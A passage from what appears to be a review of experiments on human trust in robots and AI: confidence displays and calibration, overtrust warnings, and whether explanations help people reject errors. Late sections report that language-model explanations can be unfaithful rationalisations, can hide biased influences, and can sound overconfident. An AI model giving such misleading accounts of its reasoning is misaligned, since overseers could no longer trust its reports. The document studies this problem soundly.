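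The derived figures support the same conclusion. People who heard only the verdict rejected more than a fifth of the faulty robot's good advice, so a trust rating of 4.31 may have been too low for a robot that was right five times in six. If so, some of the later rise in trust would be a correction. Mission success may also help explain why the ratings were nearly equal. Teams that heard a robot's confidence succeeded in 97.1 percent of missions with the faulty robot and 94.7 percent with the flawless one, so participants who judged their robot by mission success had little reason to rate the two differently.

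Another interpretation is that people had lost sight of how bad the robot was. The trust score came from questions about the robot's ability, and its camera missed as many gunmen when it stated its confidence as when it did not. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, trust was better calibrated when the robots did not state their confidence, since people trusted the flawless robot much more than the faulty one. When the robots did state their confidence, their quality made almost no difference to trust, even though people still accepted more than a quarter of the faulty robot's wrong advice.

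The scale may explain part of that disappearance. All the ratings except those of the faulty robots without useful explanations lie between 6 and 7, which leaves little room to distinguish a good robot from a very good one. The researchers tested every pair of groups but did not report the result for 6.15 against 6.18, because they thought it made little sense to compare robots of different ability. That result is needed to judge whether trust tracked ability. With the sensor readings, the two robots' ratings converged less, remaining half a point apart.

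Both readings are probably right, one about decisions and the other about trust ratings. The authors have a strong case on decisions. People learned to use the robot well, and it would be odd to call the explanation a failure because they also liked the robot. But the trust ratings had become useless for judging the robot itself, so a fire service that used them to choose between the two scouts might well buy the one with the broken camera.

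The difference would matter most if the explanations stopped. Participants who trust the robot's verdicts may keep accepting them without the confidence levels, while those who trust only the two together should become more careful. Researchers could test this by stopping the faulty robot's explanations after the third mission and comparing how much wrong advice people then accepted with how much people who had never heard an explanation accepted. They could also ask everyone how many of the 24 verdicts had been wrong. If people who heard the robot's confidence levels answered "about four", it would be hard to call their high trust a mistake.

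### Feeling that one understands

The experiment also measured transparency with a questionnaire. Participants rated statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process", but nobody tested whether they understood it. With the faulty robot, the average rating rose from 3.66 to 5.51 when the robot stated its confidence. A confidence level doesn't explain how the robot reached its verdict, and Wang and colleagues found it concerning that people who heard one felt they understood the process.

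People who heard only a verdict from the flawless robot rated their understanding of it at 5.82, even though it explained nothing. Their rating was higher than that of people who heard the faulty robot's sensor readings. Those with the flawless robot seem to have felt that they understood it because it was never wrong. Ratings of trust and understanding were also strongly correlated, at 0.712. Understanding may produce trust, or both ratings may reflect a general good impression of the robot.

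People's feeling that they understand a robot can be harmless as long as its messages help them make good decisions. It becomes a problem when someone has to repair the robot, because a person who has heard only confidence levels cannot know that the camera is at fault. Wang and colleagues suggest testing participants' knowledge of what the robot can do, or letting them choose between a chemical protection suit and body armour. Someone who understood the faulty robot would know that it misses gunmen rather than chemicals, and would choose the armour when in doubt.

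## Displays of robot confidence, uncertainty and reliability

The scout robot with the faulty camera became much easier to use when it displayed its confidence, because its confidence was lower when its verdicts were wrong. Supporters of such displays think this should work in general, because a person who can see the robot's confidence can follow it when confidence is high and step in when it is low. Sceptics doubt that a real robot can estimate when it is likely to be wrong, and that people will notice a probability or read it correctly.

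The experiments test several kinds of display. A fixed reliability figure, such as "right 80 percent of the time", describes the robot's overall record and stays the same for every decision. A confidence score, such as "safe, 78 percent", applies to the current decision and changes from one to the next. Unlike the fixed figure, it can show people which decisions to check, provided the robot's numbers are sound. A triggered warning appears only when the system judges that the person is relying on it too much or too little.

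### When a stated confidence is accurate

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the standard definition of sound numbers for a robot. Let C be the confidence the robot reports, and let Y be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The robot's confidence is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

A robot's confidence is calibrated if it succeeds 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence, and likewise for every other number it reports. This describes the robot, whereas calibrated trust describes the person.

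The usual measure of how far a robot falls short is its expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the robot's N decisions into bins of similar confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that were right, and conf_b is their average confidence. Suppose a robot reports 95 percent confidence for 60 decisions, of which 48 are right, and 60 percent confidence for another 40, of which 24 are right. The robot is 15 points overconfident in the first bin and perfectly calibrated in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

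How much harm an error does depends on what people do with the number. Suppose a robot calls a building safe. The person can put on protective gear, which costs 60 seconds, or walk straight in, which costs 600 seconds if the robot is wrong. If the robot is right with probability p, walking in is better only when

600 × (1 − p) < 60, which means p > 0.9

A careful person therefore follows "safe" only when the robot's confidence is above 90 percent. If the robot reports 95 percent every time but is right only 80 percent of the time, this person enters without the gear every time and loses an average of 120 seconds per building, despite using the reported confidence correctly. They would have lost half as much time by ignoring the robot and always wearing the gear.

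The table extends the example to four robots. Each calls 100 buildings safe and is right about 80 of them.

| Reported confidence | Share actually right | What a careful person does | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 80% | Always walks in | 200 minutes |
| 80% every time | 80% | Always wears the gear | 100 minutes |
| 98% for half, 62% for the rest | 98% and 62% | Wears the gear for the second half | 60 minutes |
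| 99% for half, 92% for the rest | 98% and 62% | Always walks in | 200 minutes |

The robot that always displays 80 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its display is a fixed reliability figure and cannot separate good verdicts from bad ones. The last robot's lower number does pick out the doubtful buildings, even though the robot is badly calibrated. Someone who has learned from experience that 92 percent marks a doubtful building could wear the gear just for those buildings and lose only 60 minutes. People can learn to correct for a display like this if they find out whether the verdicts were right.

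Engineers can also correct the confidence scores in advance. Platt scaling, a remedy in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fits a curve that converts raw confidence into the success rate observed in tests. The correction matters most near the point where a person would decide differently. A robot that displays 75 percent and is right 60 percent of the time has the same 15-point error as the robot that displays 95, but a careful person would wear the gear at either 75 or 60 percent.

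### Updated confidence in aircraft and cars

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, while a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only a fixed figure for the network's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw its confidence continually updated.

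The pilots given updates on the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The last result is unusually good evidence about trust itself, because the researchers could compare the pilots' estimates with the aid's actual accuracy. Both groups had some information about reliability, which made the comparison fairer than one with pilots who had none. But the aid was not a robot, and instructor pilots are used to acting on instruments, so the benefit may be smaller for people who are not.

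In a 2013 simulator experiment by Helldin and colleagues, some drivers of an automated car saw seven bars in the instrument cluster, one for each level of the car's uncertainty. They took over from the car faster than drivers without the bars and could also spend longer on tasks other than driving. They seem to have used the bars to decide when the road needed their attention. If the bars had only made them nervous, they should have spent less time on other tasks.

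*Automation Transparency*, another driving simulator study, also found that people adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty and took over more safely. But the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. The two studies' results are consistent on safety but differ on whether drivers get their free time back, which is much of the reason for having an automated car.

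### Better control without a change in trust

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) used a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a run. Operators had to keep it on the correct path without hitting anything while they did other tasks, and their pay depended on their performance. They could switch autonomy levels to take over more of the driving or leave more of it to the robot.

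Trust was measured both during the run and afterwards. An early drop in reliability affected trust during the run differently from a middle or late drop, and questionnaires given only at the end did not show the loss of trust. Trust also showed inertia, meaning it was slow to follow changes in the robot.

Holly Yanco's slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*, summarise a study she co-authored, in which twelve people worked without feedback about the robot's confidence and sixteen worked with it. Feedback made no difference to trust, but operators with feedback divided control between themselves and the robot better. They also reported more workload and switched modes more often.

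This result fits poorly with the causal chain in the SAT model, where a display improves decisions by first bringing trust into line with reliability. Here decisions improved but trust did not change. That may be fortunate, because if trust changes slowly, a display that worked only through trust would often help too late. An operator can take the controls when the robot reports low confidence without first revising their opinion of the robot.

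The evidence is thin, though. The people with feedback averaged 22 years old and those without it 37, so age could account for some of the difference. According to the wider project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, status feedback can improve trust, which does not match the 2013 result. People also trusted the robot more when they had less awareness of the situation, according to the same summary, which would support the calibration view if confirmed.

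An earlier experiment may help explain why feedback did not change trust. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) found that participants tied their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance. In that case, information about the robot would have only a limited effect on their trust.

Because feedback added work, Yanco recommends giving it only when the robot is failing. This reduces the work, but silence then implies that the robot is working well, and a robot that doesn't detect its own failure will also be silent.

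### Warnings triggered by overtrust

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested a warning that also depends on the person's behaviour. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road with 30 checkpoints. At each one, they either let the drone look for potholes automatically or inspected a photograph themselves. They could see a reliability indicator throughout.

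For the first six checkpoints, the weather was good and the drone's automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time. Then a thunderstorm darkened the view, and the indicator showed the drone's accuracy falling to 50 percent. People inspecting by hand were still right about 86 percent of the time, so they should have taken over.

The system inferred overtrust from two conditions:

person's trust in the drone > person's confidence in themselves

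person's actual success rate > drone's actual success rate

It could not observe the first condition directly, so it inferred that condition from a person's choice of automatic inspection. The researchers supplied the second condition. A warning appeared when someone chose automatic inspection in the storm after making the same mistake at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

Of the 194 participants, 116 got far enough to be included. One group received no warning, and each of the others received a different kind. The table gives their results during the storm, from the 10th checkpoint to the 15th.

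| Warning | People | Inspected by hand | Correct inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 29 | 63% | 72% |

In good weather, the groups inspected between 11 and 20 percent of checkpoints by hand. Every group with a warning inspected significantly more often in the storm, while the group without one did not. Only the written message led to significantly more manual inspection than no warning. It also improved sensitivity, the team's ability to tell roads with potholes from roads without them. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant.

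Okamura and Yamada conclude that a continuous display may not be enough to bring people out of overtrust, and they contrast this with McGuirl and Sarter's result. But all five groups in Okamura and Yamada's study had the indicator, so the experiment could not show what people would have done without it. Participants also had only a short time to learn what a lower reading meant, and they never found out whether an inspection was correct. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots presumably knew something had gone wrong when they stalled the simulator.

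The written message may also have worked as an instruction to inspect by hand. If people are right 86 percent of the time by hand and the drone is right 50 percent of the time, a group that inspects 63 percent of checkpoints by hand should get about 73 percent right, and the actual figure was 72. People did more of the work themselves, which was always the right choice because the storm never ended. Showing that the message calibrated their trust would require the weather to clear and people to go back to using the drone.

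Choosing the automatic option isn't always a sign of trust either. Okamura and Yamada expected it to take 10 seconds, compared with 15 by hand, so some people may have chosen it to save time. They acknowledge that people value speed and less effort, and suggest adding a factor to their formula to account for this. Their later paper, *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, also covers undertrust. *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, a doctoral dissertation, models a person's workload together with their trust, so that a decision aid can respond to both.

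All these systems need a good estimate of their own reliability. An overconfident drone would still estimate that it was better than the person at finding potholes, so it would never show the warning.

### A scout robot that states its confidence

In *Is It My looks?* (2018), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues used the simulated scout robot again but avoided a problem with the 2016 experiment, whose groups had been recruited at different times. Each of 61 students at a US military school worked with all eight versions of the robot, one per mission, in varying order.

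The robot labeled each of 15 buildings safe or dangerous and was wrong about three. On half of the missions it also stated its confidence as a percentage, which again tended to be lower when the label was wrong.

Protective gear took 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off, and entering a dangerous building without it added a three-minute penalty. By the earlier arithmetic, a person should have skipped the gear at a building the robot called safe only if the robot was more than about 78 percent likely to be right. They couldn't wear the gear every time, because putting it on and taking it off at all 15 buildings would have used up the ten minutes allowed for the mission.

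| | Verdict only | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty part | 41.4% | 27.5% |
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

Trust rose by two points while compliance fell by ten, so the display did not make people more obedient. Wang and colleagues describe people who heard only the robot's verdict as overtrusting it, but those people gave it low trust ratings. They still relied on it too much, probably because they had no better information.

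The researchers treat 78.9 percent compliance as well calibrated because it is close to the robot's 80 percent accuracy, but people who overrode the robot at random could comply at the same rate. The rise in correct decisions is better evidence. If each building had one correct choice, the averages imply that people who heard only the robot's verdict accepted nearly all of the wrong advice and about 87 percent of the right advice. When they heard the robot's confidence, they accepted about a third of the wrong advice and 90 percent of the right advice. These estimates are rough, but the gain clearly came from rejecting bad advice.

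The gap in trust was just as large after the first mission (2.91 against 5.00), before anyone had met a second robot. This suggests that the gap was not simply a result of having people work with every version, which may make a silent robot look worse after a talkative one.

When the robot stated its confidence, people felt they understood it better, but they were worse at naming the part that needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that without the percentages, people had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the robot. The drawback matters more for someone who has to decide whether to take the robot out again the next day than for a soldier with a mechanic at base.

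After the first mission, people trusted a dog-like robot less than a wheeled one (3.58 against 4.39), but from the second mission onwards the difference was no longer significant. Some versions of the robot also admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This had no significant overall effect on any measure, though it may have raised trust slightly when the robot gave only verdicts (from 2.86 to 3.13), but not when it also gave its confidence. People had little basis for judging the promise, because nobody worked with the same robot again.

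### Robots driven by language models

The scout's confidence came from a model with explicit probabilities. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produce movements. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* finds that these models' confidence is miscalibrated. Besides Platt scaling, it proposes prompt ensembles, which combine the model's confidence across several wordings of the same instruction. If a robot's confidence is high for "put the cup on the shelf" but low for "place the cup on the shelf", the first value was probably too high.

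A robot with a language model can also describe its confidence in words. *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) presents a method for getting such agents to express their confidence in both what they perceive and what they do as they explore and act. Separating the two would help a supervisor decide how to step in. If a robot reports high confidence that an object is a wine glass but low confidence that it can lift it, the supervisor can lift the glass instead of telling the robot what it is.

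The evidence on whether people use spoken confidence well comes from software that answers questions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people adjusted their reliance to how confident the model seemed, and in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve people's accuracy as well as their trust. However, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on models that sound more confident than they should.

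The second paper also suggests that training on human preferences may be one cause of the overconfidence, because people tend to prefer answers that sound certain. If so, a robot built on a model trained this way could sound sure of its grip on an object it has never been tested on. The remedy is to check the robot's words against its record. If a robot says "probably" before 50 attempts and succeeds in 35, then "probably" means 70 percent for that robot, and a listener who takes it to mean 90 percent will rely on the robot too much.

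### Numbers, words, icons and colour

A common objection is that people ignore or misread probabilities, so even a well-calibrated robot's confidence reports would be useless. Research on risk communication, which Wang and colleagues used in designing the scout's messages, gives this objection some support. In one study, people gave numbers less weight when they also had anecdotal evidence. If a robot reports 60 percent confidence along with a vivid account of what its camera saw, the account may therefore influence people more than the number.

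The same research suggests that format matters. People prefer to receive probabilities as numbers because numbers are accurate, but they use words when they tell others about a probability. In a study of medical choices, people did better with percentages, such as 67 percent, than with frequencies, such as 2 out of 3. The scout's teammates evidently used its percentages, since they would be unlikely to reject so much more of the wrong advice otherwise. Helldin's drivers did well with bars and no numbers.

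Icons have been less effective when people had to work out how to respond to them. The faint halos that marked uncertain information about the Army's squad robot did not improve understanding. In the drone experiment, the red triangle and cartoon eyes were hard to miss, but the written message changed people's choices more. Okamura and Yamada tentatively advise that a warning should be easy to notice and indicate a possible next action. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of colour, because the triangle also differed from the other warnings in shape and meaning. Robots can also signal low confidence through movement. In *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013), a robot slowly turns to the person before giving low-confidence advice.

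Design can prevent inattention more easily than misreading. If using protective gear takes 60 seconds and wrongly going without it loses 600, "dangerous, 60 percent" and "safe, 85 percent" both call for the gear. Someone who follows the verdict whenever the number looks fairly high will wrongly go without it in the second case. The robot could instead do the calculation and advise the person to wear the gear, which would suit most people most of the time. But if a damaged strap means the gear takes five minutes, walking in without it makes sense when the robot is more than 50 percent confident that it is safe. A rescuer who has heard only "wear the gear" cannot know whether the robot's confidence was above that level.

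## The content, form and truth of explanations

A rescuer who hears only "wear the gear" doesn't know why the robot recommends it. A reason may not help if nobody can test it, as with the evacuation robot's claim about the closest exit. Some researchers conclude that robots need a better kind of explanation, while others suspect that such an explanation would only be more persuasive.

The experiments are hard to compare because explanations can differ in content, form and truth, and many studies change more than one of these at once. Suppose a robot carrying a tray stops at the kitchen door. The content of its explanation could be the reason it stopped (the doorway is too narrow), a limit on its abilities (it can't judge gaps to within five centimetres) or the steps it took (it measured the doorway, compared it with the tray and rejected the route). The form could be a sentence on a screen,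 a spoken remark or a live drawing of the tray and the gap.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the action. If a robot stopped because its battery was low, the explanation "the doorway is too narrow" is unfaithful, even if it is true. If someone widens the doorway in response, the robot still won't move.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared live displays of a robot's decisions with a written summary. The robot learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove fitted with force sensors. It chose each action by combining a planner with a touch model. The planner had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. The touch model used the forces on the gripper to predict what a human demonstrator would do next.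 Touch matters because nobody can see how hard the gripper is pressing on the cap.

The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times. It succeeded significantly more often when it used both parts than when it used either one alone. Neither part was significantly better than the other overall, but the touch model did better on the bottle whose lid had to be pinched in the right places.

The researchers then showed 150 students two videos of the robot with the same bottle. It opened the bottle in one and failed in the other. Everyone saw the same videos, but each of five groups of 30 saw something different beside them:

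- One group saw no explanation.
- One saw the planner's decisions as a live diagram.
- One saw a live picture of the gripper, which turned from green to red as the force increased.
- One saw both live displays.
- One read a summary, after each video, of why the robot had succeeded or failed. An example is that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new run without any explanation and, after each action, chose which of eight actions would come next. Guessing would have been right 12.5 percent of the time. Edmonds and colleagues give these averages:

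| Explanation | Trust (0–100) | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Plan and touch | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Plan only | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Touch only | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Both groups that saw the plan trusted the robot significantly more than the group with no explanation and the group with the summary. The touch display alone did not raise trust significantly.

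Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot's software that best foster trust are not necessarily those that help it most with the task. The touch model was important for the hardest lock, but showing its force readings alongside the plan raised trust by less than a point. A designer who chose displays by their trust ratings would therefore leave the force readings out. The researchers suggest that watching the plan probably makes people feel that the robot is deciding rationally, and that force readings may be too tedious to have this effect. If they are right, the plan raised trust partly through the impression it made, as the inflation view would predict.

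The comparison between the live plan and the summary doesn't isolate the effect of form, because the summary also contained less detail, came after the action, and was written by the researchers from the robot's action plan. The maze experiments, in which a highlighted path led to less overreliance than written directions, are a cleaner test of form.

### Predicting a success but never a failure

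Everyone had seen the same robot succeed once and fail once, so differences in its performance cannot explain the extra 11 points of trust. The extra trust might still be justified, because people who saw the plan predicted the robot's actions better.

These predictions are more useful as a measure of understanding than of trust. Edmonds and colleagues treat them as a second measure of trust because, they argue, people trust a robot more when they can predict it. But someone who can predict that a robot will crush a bottle has no reason to hand it one. In the experiment, people who read the summary predicted the robot's actions significantly better than people who saw no explanation, but trusted it slightly less.

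The evidence that understanding improved is also stronger than the evidence that trust did. Five groups give ten pairwise comparisons, so a strict correction requires a p-value below 0.005. The gains in prediction for the two groups that saw the plan meet this threshold (p = 0.002 and 0.004), but the differences in trust do not (p = 0.019 to 0.030).

However, people only had to predict a successful run. They showed that they had learned the usual order of actions, but not that they could recognise a run that was going wrong. If the robot pushed, twisted and pulled in the usual order but pressed too lightly to release the lock, someone who had learned the plan would predict every action correctly and still be surprised when the cap stayed on. The touch display did little for trust, but it might have been the one that revealed the weak push.

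The experiment shows that a live plan can raise trust and help people anticipate normal behaviour, but it can't show whether the extra trust was calibrated. Researchers could test this by stopping the video of a failed run just before the end and asking people whether the cap will come off, or by letting people take the bottle away from the robot.

### Showing what a robot does when it matters

An explanation can also consist of examples. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people how a robot acts in the situations where its choice of action matters most. Let Q(s, a) be the future reward that the robot expects if it takes action a in situation s. The situation is critical when

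highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose a car has five possible actions. On an empty road their values might be 10, 9, 9, 9 and 8, so the best is only 1 point above the average. If the car in front brakes hard, the values might be 10 for braking and −40 for everything else, and the gap grows to 40 points.

The robot's own estimates determine which situations serve as examples, so the examples reflect what it has learned. If a self-driving car's examples show pedestrians only at crossings, a passenger has reason to watch for people crossing elsewhere.

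In the first of two online studies, 72 people judged a program that played the video game Pong. The researchers made up examples of its behavior by hand so that each set had at most one flaw. People who saw the program make the wrong move in a critical situation trusted it less and were less willing to use it than people who saw only correct moves. Ratings were not significantly lower when the examples left out an important situation or treated a harmless one as critical. People can see a wrong move, but they notice a missing example only if they think of it unprompted. Some people were also too cautious, as almost half of those who had seen only correct moves said they would still take control in a critical situation.

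In the second study, 60 people judged two neural networks trained to steer a simulated car through traffic. The better one crashed once every 700 time steps and the worse one once every 640, but the worse one failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. One group saw each network's behaviour in ten critical situations, another saw a minute of driving, and the third saw the network's behaviour in random situations.

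Only people who had seen the critical situations were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse driver than from the better one. Their trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly, so a researcher with only the questionnaire might have concluded that the examples had no effect.

The group that saw critical situations was also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either driver. In signal detection terms, the examples seem to have improved sensitivity while shifting bias towards leaving the robot alone. This is good evidence for calibration, but the significant result combines seven traffic situations. It therefore shows that people could tell the worse driver from the better one, but not that they would take over when it was about to crash. Participants also only rated how likely they were to take control, without having to do it.

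Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies heavily on the user knowing the task well enough to spot a mistake. This is reasonable to expect for driving, but someone who has never performed surgery would find it harder to spot mistakes when supervising a surgical robot.

### Seven kinds of explanation and no change in reliance

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more kinds of explanation than the other experiments here, but they used a virtual agent shown only in photographs of a small humanoid robot. The agent gave suggestions to 286 participants as they answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In the main part of the experiment, it was wrong on 5 of 14 questions.

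One group received no explanations, and each of the other groups received one kind. Participants rated how well they could understand and use the explanations on 30 items, for a total between 30 and 210, and completed Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire.

| Explanation | What it contained | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to win | 177 | 64.7 |
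| Case-based | Three similar examples with their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| Templated language | A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | Scores for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Crowd-sourced | The share of experts who chose the answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart of three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | – | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability scores | A probability for each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

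Neither trust nor acceptance of right or wrong suggestions differed significantly between the groups. This counts against the idea that any explanation inflates trust, since trust scores were slightly lower with four of the seven kinds of explanation than with none. The results do not support the idea that explanations calibrate reliance either. They also do not match the warning in the paper's closing discussion that several kinds may increase reliance on wrong advice.

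People who rated the explanations highly also tended to trust the agent more (a correlation of 0.56). Silva and colleagues take this to confirm that an explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy. But the groups that received better explanations did not trust the agent significantly more, as they should have if better explanations caused more trust. People who liked the agent may simply have rated everything about it highly.

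The explanations were unlikely to expose an error. The researchers wrote them all, and when the agent was wrong, they wrote an explanation that supported the wrong answer. People could catch a mistake only by using their own common sense, which they could have used just as well without an explanation. The agent also had no real reasoning process for an explanation to report, so the experiment compares ways of sounding reasonable and cannot test the effect of accurately reporting an agent's reasoning.

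People's stated agreement with wrong suggestions did not match how often they accepted them. On average, they agreed slightly with wrong suggestions that came with a decision tree (10.8, where a negative score means disagreement) and disagreed slightly with those that came with feature scores (−13.7) or templated sentences (−13.5). Yet they accepted wrong suggestions about equally often with all three types of explanation. Silva and colleagues treat the ratings cautiously because each came from a single question, but the mismatch suggests that some people went along with answers they did not agree with.

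People in the experiment also said they understood the agent's reasoning better when they read a sentence such as "85% of experts agreed on this answer" than when they saw a table with 85 percent beside the same answer. This difference may not be due to form alone. Silva and colleagues describe the information as the same, but the sentence attributes the number to experts, while the table gives only the agent's own probabilities. Someone could reasonably find the opinion of experts more informative.

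### A plausible reason that is false

Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied an explanation that was plainly untrue. Online participants saw a picture of a person or a small humanoid robot holding a box of cookies. The person or robot said it had been having food with friends and offered the participant one of the leftover cookies. In half the scenarios, it also offered two dollars to anyone who ate a cookie.

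The researchers analysed answers from 292 people. Participants rated the story's plausibility on a scale from 1 to 7, giving it an average of 5.45 when it came from the person and 2.75 when it came from the robot. People who found the story more plausible suspected fewer hidden motives, trusted the speaker more and were more likely to accept the cookie. According to the paper, each extra point of plausibility multiplied the odds of accepting by 7.68. This number does not describe the robot alone, because the relationship differed between the person and the robot.

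Lebrun and colleagues recommend that robots give plausible explanations, which is sound advice if the explanations are also true. In their scenario, the implausible explanation was useful because it alerted people that the robot was saying something false. If the robot had said that a café had baked too many cookies, that could have been just as false, but nobody would have had a reason to doubt it.

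The experiment can't show that plausibility caused the trust. The researchers measured how plausible each person found the story but did not vary it separately, and they asked about it only after the person had decided about the cookie. Someone might have come to believe the robot because they had already accepted. There was also no right answer about whether to eat the cookie, so a higher rate of acceptance can't be classed as either overreliance or good judgement.

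### Explanations that a language model writes

Language models widen the gap between plausible and faithful explanations because they can produce a sensible-sounding reason for almost anything a robot does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation through the same process as its answer, without access to how it reached that answer, so the explanation is unlikely to come from genuine introspection. Asking for an explanation may even change the answer the model is supposed to explain.

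Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside the model. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the factors that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually affected the answer. To identify the actual influences, the method changes one element of a question at a time and checks whether the answer changes. Some explanations did not reveal the influence of social bias, and others misstated which medical evidence had affected the answer.

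Such explanations can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models tried to predict how a model would answer related questions, with and without its explanation. For the best-performing models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But one model explained its choice in a dilemma about pedestrians, then contradicted that explanation by swerving when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Explanations can therefore be informative on average and still badly mislead someone about a particular decision. The predictors were also language models, so people might benefit less from the same explanations.

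The language model that explains a robot's action may not have chosen that action. Many robots run a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that the robot works through repeatedly. A designer can give a language model the tree and its current state and ask why the robot did something. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) point out that nothing guarantees the answer matches how the tree reached its decision. They instead compute explanations from a causal model of the tree by searching for changes that would have led to a different decision.

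In one of their examples, a robot ends a memory exercise after the user makes a mistake. A caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The computed explanation is that the robot rated the user's frustration at 0.8 and would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. If the caregiver can see that the user is calm, this explanation shows that the estimate was wrong. A language model might instead say that the user had practised enough for one day. That sounds kinder and more natural, but it would give the caregiver no reason to suspect the estimate.

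People don't always find fluent explanations clearer or more trustworthy. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a behaviour tree less understandable and less trustworthy than explanations from fixed templates.

In some newer robots, the same model writes out its reasoning and then produces the movement. Even though the reasons come first, they may not be faithful, because the model can still take a shortcut from the camera image to the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose written reason for changing lanes is that a fallen tree blocks the road. If that reason is faithful, the car should carry straight on when the tree is gone. Similarly, if someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the written reasoning, the car should turn right.

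Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of a driving model in 200 scenes. The later version had further training that rewarded it for staying close to an expert driver's path. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether those reasons fitted the scene. The later version's sideways positioning improved most reliably where its reasons were better, but it also often improved where the reasons had stayed the same or got worse. The researchers describe the link between good reasons and good driving as weak and inconclusive. A passenger therefore shouldn't infer from a sensible explanation that the car is driving well, although the result doesn't prove that the reasons were unfaithful.

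The team then trained a model to give reasons that fitted the scene, one another and the resulting movement. The paper acknowledges that a model could pass all these checks without using its stated reasons to choose its movements. This training might therefore only produce more convincing rationalisations. More encouragingly, the trained model responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to artificially altered scenes, which test whether a model's reasons and actions change with the situation. The experiment did not measure whether passengers would trust either model or know when to take over.

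### Which explanations help people reject errors

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment on software answers mentioned earlier. The 308 participants saw answers with and without explanations and with and without links to sources. Explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, while sources and visible contradictions reduced it. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, not an account of how the software had reached it.

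Both additions made people more confident in their final answers and led them to rate the software's justification more highly. But the additions had opposite effects on errors, which the ratings alone would not have shown.

The result for contradictions is less certain. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and these contradictions arose naturally instead of being added at random, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious.

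The table sets these results beside those of earlier experiments, with acceptance of errors separate from ratings.

| What people received | Wrong advice or actions | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons why a software aid might err, given in advance (Dzindolet) | Relied more on a poor aid | Trust rose |
| The reason for each detour (RoboLeader) | Accepted less often | Trust fell |
| Readings from three sensors (the scout robot) | Accepted less often, by estimate | Trust rose |
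| Behaviour in critical situations (Huang) | More inclined to take over from the worse driver | No significant change in trust |
| A live plan (Edmonds) | Not tested | Trust rose |
| Seven kinds of explanation in a quiz (Silva) | No significant change | No significant change in trust |
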